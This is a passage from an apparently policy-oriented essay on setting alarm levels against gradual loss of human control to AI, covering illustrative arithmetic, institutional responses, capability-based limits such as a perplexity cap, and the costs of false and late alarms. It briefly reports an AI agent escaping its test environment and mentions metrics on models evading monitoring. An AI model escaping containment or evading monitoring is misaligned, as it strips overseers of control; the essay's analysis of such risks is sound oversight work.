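Given a level at which reversal becomes impossible, the timing of an alarm is simple arithmetic:

alarm level = level of no return + yearly fall × years needed to respond

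In this illustration, an index of human influence starts at 100 and falls by 3.375 points a year, the average of the four markers in the earlier worked example. Reversal becomes impossible at 50. A response takes eight years: two to pass a law, one to set up an agency and five to train its staff. To leave that much time, the alarm has to be set at 50 + 3.375 × 8 = 77. The index reaches 77 after 6.8 years and 50 after 14.8 years.

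At that moment the institutional marker would be at about 86, the military marker at 83, the cultural marker at 73 and the economic marker at 66. None would have fallen to 50, so people would still count as in control under any of the rules for combining them. Ministers would have to start something expensive while every official measure showed that control was intact.

Small changes to the assumptions move the alarm a long way:

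| Assumption | Published figure at which to act | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 77 | 6.8 |
| Published figures are two years old | 84 | 6.8 |
| The index falls by 5 points a year | 90 | 2 |
| Trained staff are already in place | 60 | 11.8 |

A faster fall is the most dangerous change, because a government might not notice it in time. If the index had been falling slowly for years and then started falling 5 points a year just as the alarm sounded at 77, it would be at 37 by the time the new staff were ready. The response could also take longer, since five years of training assumes that somebody still knows enough to teach. But the calculation assumes the response has no effect until it is finished, and a law that helped from the first day would allow a later alarm.

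The last row of the table shows the value of preparing. Because the government in the example already has trained staff, it can wait five more years, by which time the evidence would be much clearer. To pass the reversibility test that Moon and Boudreaux recommend, an organisation would have to keep people with the expertise, its institutional knowledge, and the arrangements people need to deliberate together.

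A benefits office could test whether it can still work without AI by holding a week-long drill each year, in which staff decide claims on their own and auditors record the backlog and error rate. Hospitals similarly test their emergency generators by running them, because one left idle for ten years may not start. If the backlog took two weeks to clear after the 2027 drill and three months after the 2032 drill, the office would be losing its ability to decide claims without AI, regardless of its policy on human oversight.

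### What to do under each criterion

An alarm also needs a response to go with it, and the response depends on which kind of control people are losing.

For institutions, Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions in high-stakes fields, such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what makes a decision legitimate in each field and how reversible it needs to be. On the five-seat committee from the earlier example, humans would keep at least three seats. Moon and Boudreaux also want researchers to develop tests of whether an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions or shapes the options those people see. The US standards agency, NIST, could then report the make-up of coalitions alongside an AI system's reliability and security.

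Reserving a minimum number of seats for people wouldn't help if they approved whatever the system put on the agenda. Sahoo proposes a stricter rule, requiring people to deliberate for themselves on certain major decisions. Sahoo accepts that these decisions would be slower and perhaps worse, because making them would keep people in practice. That seems reasonable for a constitutional amendment or a declaration of war, but wasteful for most of what a government does.

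Economic measures such as taxing AI companies and widening their ownership have to come before the companies can afford to block them. To delay that point, Sahoo suggests barriers between the economy and politics, including limits on corporate political speech. American courts would probably strike down such limits, though other countries could adopt them.

Limits on autonomous force need agreement between rivals, which makes them the slowest to negotiate. They also get harder to accept every year, because an army that has trained around AI loses more by giving it up.

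Protecting independent judgement could start with a habit Boudreaux described to RAND. He sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him. Ministries could require their analysts to do the same, and schools could require it of their pupils, but the full benefit wouldn't come until those pupils had grown up.

Setting the date early is also hard because AI advice may still seem to be working well at that point. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI makes them worse off by eroding shared knowledge, according to a summary by the MIT Stone Center. A government acting early enough would therefore be asking people to rely less on a tool that had so far helped them.

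The table combines the yearly falls from the earlier example with invented response times. Each alarm level is again based on the assumption that reversal becomes impossible at 50.

| Criterion | Measure | Years to respond | Alarm level | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Minimum human participation | 4 | 58 | 21 |
| Economic | Taxes and ownership | 6 | 80 | 4 |
| Military | Limits on autonomous force | 15 | 87.5 | 5 |
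| Cultural | Protection of independent judgement | 12 | 98 | 0.5 |

The economic marker is the first to reach 50, in year 10, but work on culture has to start almost ten years before that. A government that dealt with the problems in the order they became serious would start too late on both culture and military force. The date for institutions is year 21, but a legislature has to be working properly in year 1 because it must pass the other three measures.

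### Triggers based on what AI can do

These alarms all go off only after people have lost some influence. Governments and companies could instead act on what AI systems can do, before anyone adopts the systems.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a trigger of this kind on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

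The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model might give it one in five, for a perplexity of 5. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

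The main drawback of a limit on loss is that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149 on a scale of overall ability, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

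A company could also make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. If the limit covered only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make AI behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's perplexity scores support the main criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Chatbots became part of ordinary life during those years, but an alarm based on perplexity alone would have given almost no warning of that change.

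*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming the measure. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to words that do occur. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply, because the rules could improve once they existed.

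A limit on capability has a more basic problem as a warning of gradual disempowerment, which better measures of ability wouldn't solve. If a company built an extremely capable model but never deployed it, the limit would trigger a false alarm, because nobody would have lost any influence. The limit would also trigger no alarm if every company stopped at the abilities of 2026, even though employers and ministries could go on replacing people for another ten years with the models they already had.

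Kaplan's additional metrics come closer to measuring influence. They cover how able a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that such questions deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. But Kaplan's and Anthropic's measures concern only a handful of companies, and a hospital or a tax office could lose control of its decisions without changing any of these measures.

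Capability measures are probably most useful for estimating how fast influence will soon fall. If new models could suddenly do most office work, the index would probably fall faster over the next few years, and a government could raise its alarm level from 77 to 90 without waiting for the faster fall to show up in its statistics.

### False alarms, late alarms and fatalism

Whether to sound an alarm on uncertain evidence depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. In the simplest case, acting makes sense when:

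*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *L*)

Here *p* is the chance that control will be lost unless people act now, *F* is the harm from acting needlessly, and *L* is the harm from failing to act in time. If failing to act in time would do 20 times as much harm as acting needlessly, people should act once the chance passes about 5%. If both would do equal harm, they should wait until it passes 50%.

A permanent loss of control could make *L* enormous, but *F* can be large too, so the size of *L* may not justify acting on almost any suspicion. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped its test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A pause across the industry could also delay new medicines.

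Stopping early can make later progress faster, an effect Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. While a limit is in force, researchers keep finding better ways to train models, and the first company to escape the limit can use all of them at once. Larsen and colleagues think the time gained outweighs this drawback unless the later burst of progress does greater harm. That is plausible if people use the time to train staff and pass laws, but much less so if they only wait.

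Repeated false alarms also make people trust warnings less. About 70% of tornado warnings in the United States are false, and forecasters keep issuing them because people lose little by spending half an hour in a basement. Restructuring an economy is too disruptive to do in response to warnings that are wrong so often. A sensible plan would therefore require stronger evidence for more disruptive steps. Keeping staff in practice, running yearly drills and publishing the figures take little effort, so a small chance of losing control is enough to justify them. Capping the abilities of AI systems or removing them from public services would need much stronger evidence.

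Officials are still likely to err on the late side, because a false alarm is obvious and somebody gets blamed for it, while a late alarm may not look like a mistake until years afterwards, when the officials responsible have retired.

Announcing that control is already lost carries a different risk, because people may believe it and give up. Voters who think elections no longer matter may stay at home. Young civil servants may see no point in learning a job that AI will do anyway, and the skills needed to recover control would then disappear faster. Any estimate of how many people would react like this is a guess, and some might instead be angry enough to organise. But a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have good reason to encourage the belief that it was too late.

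Sahoo's claim that ordinary safeguards don't change the endpoint could discourage people in this way, even though Sahoo also finds that protected budgets would roughly double the time available. The critic's argument about the net helps correct this. Anyone who claims it is too late should specify for whom and with what means. It may be too late for one ministry to retrain its staff but not for ten governments acting together, just as Constantinople could retake Africa when Italy couldn't.

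In the worked example, an honest announcement in year 7 would tell legislators that they had just under eight years left at the current rate, rather than declare that humanity had lost control. It would add that the response would take all of that time and that the first law had to pass within two years.
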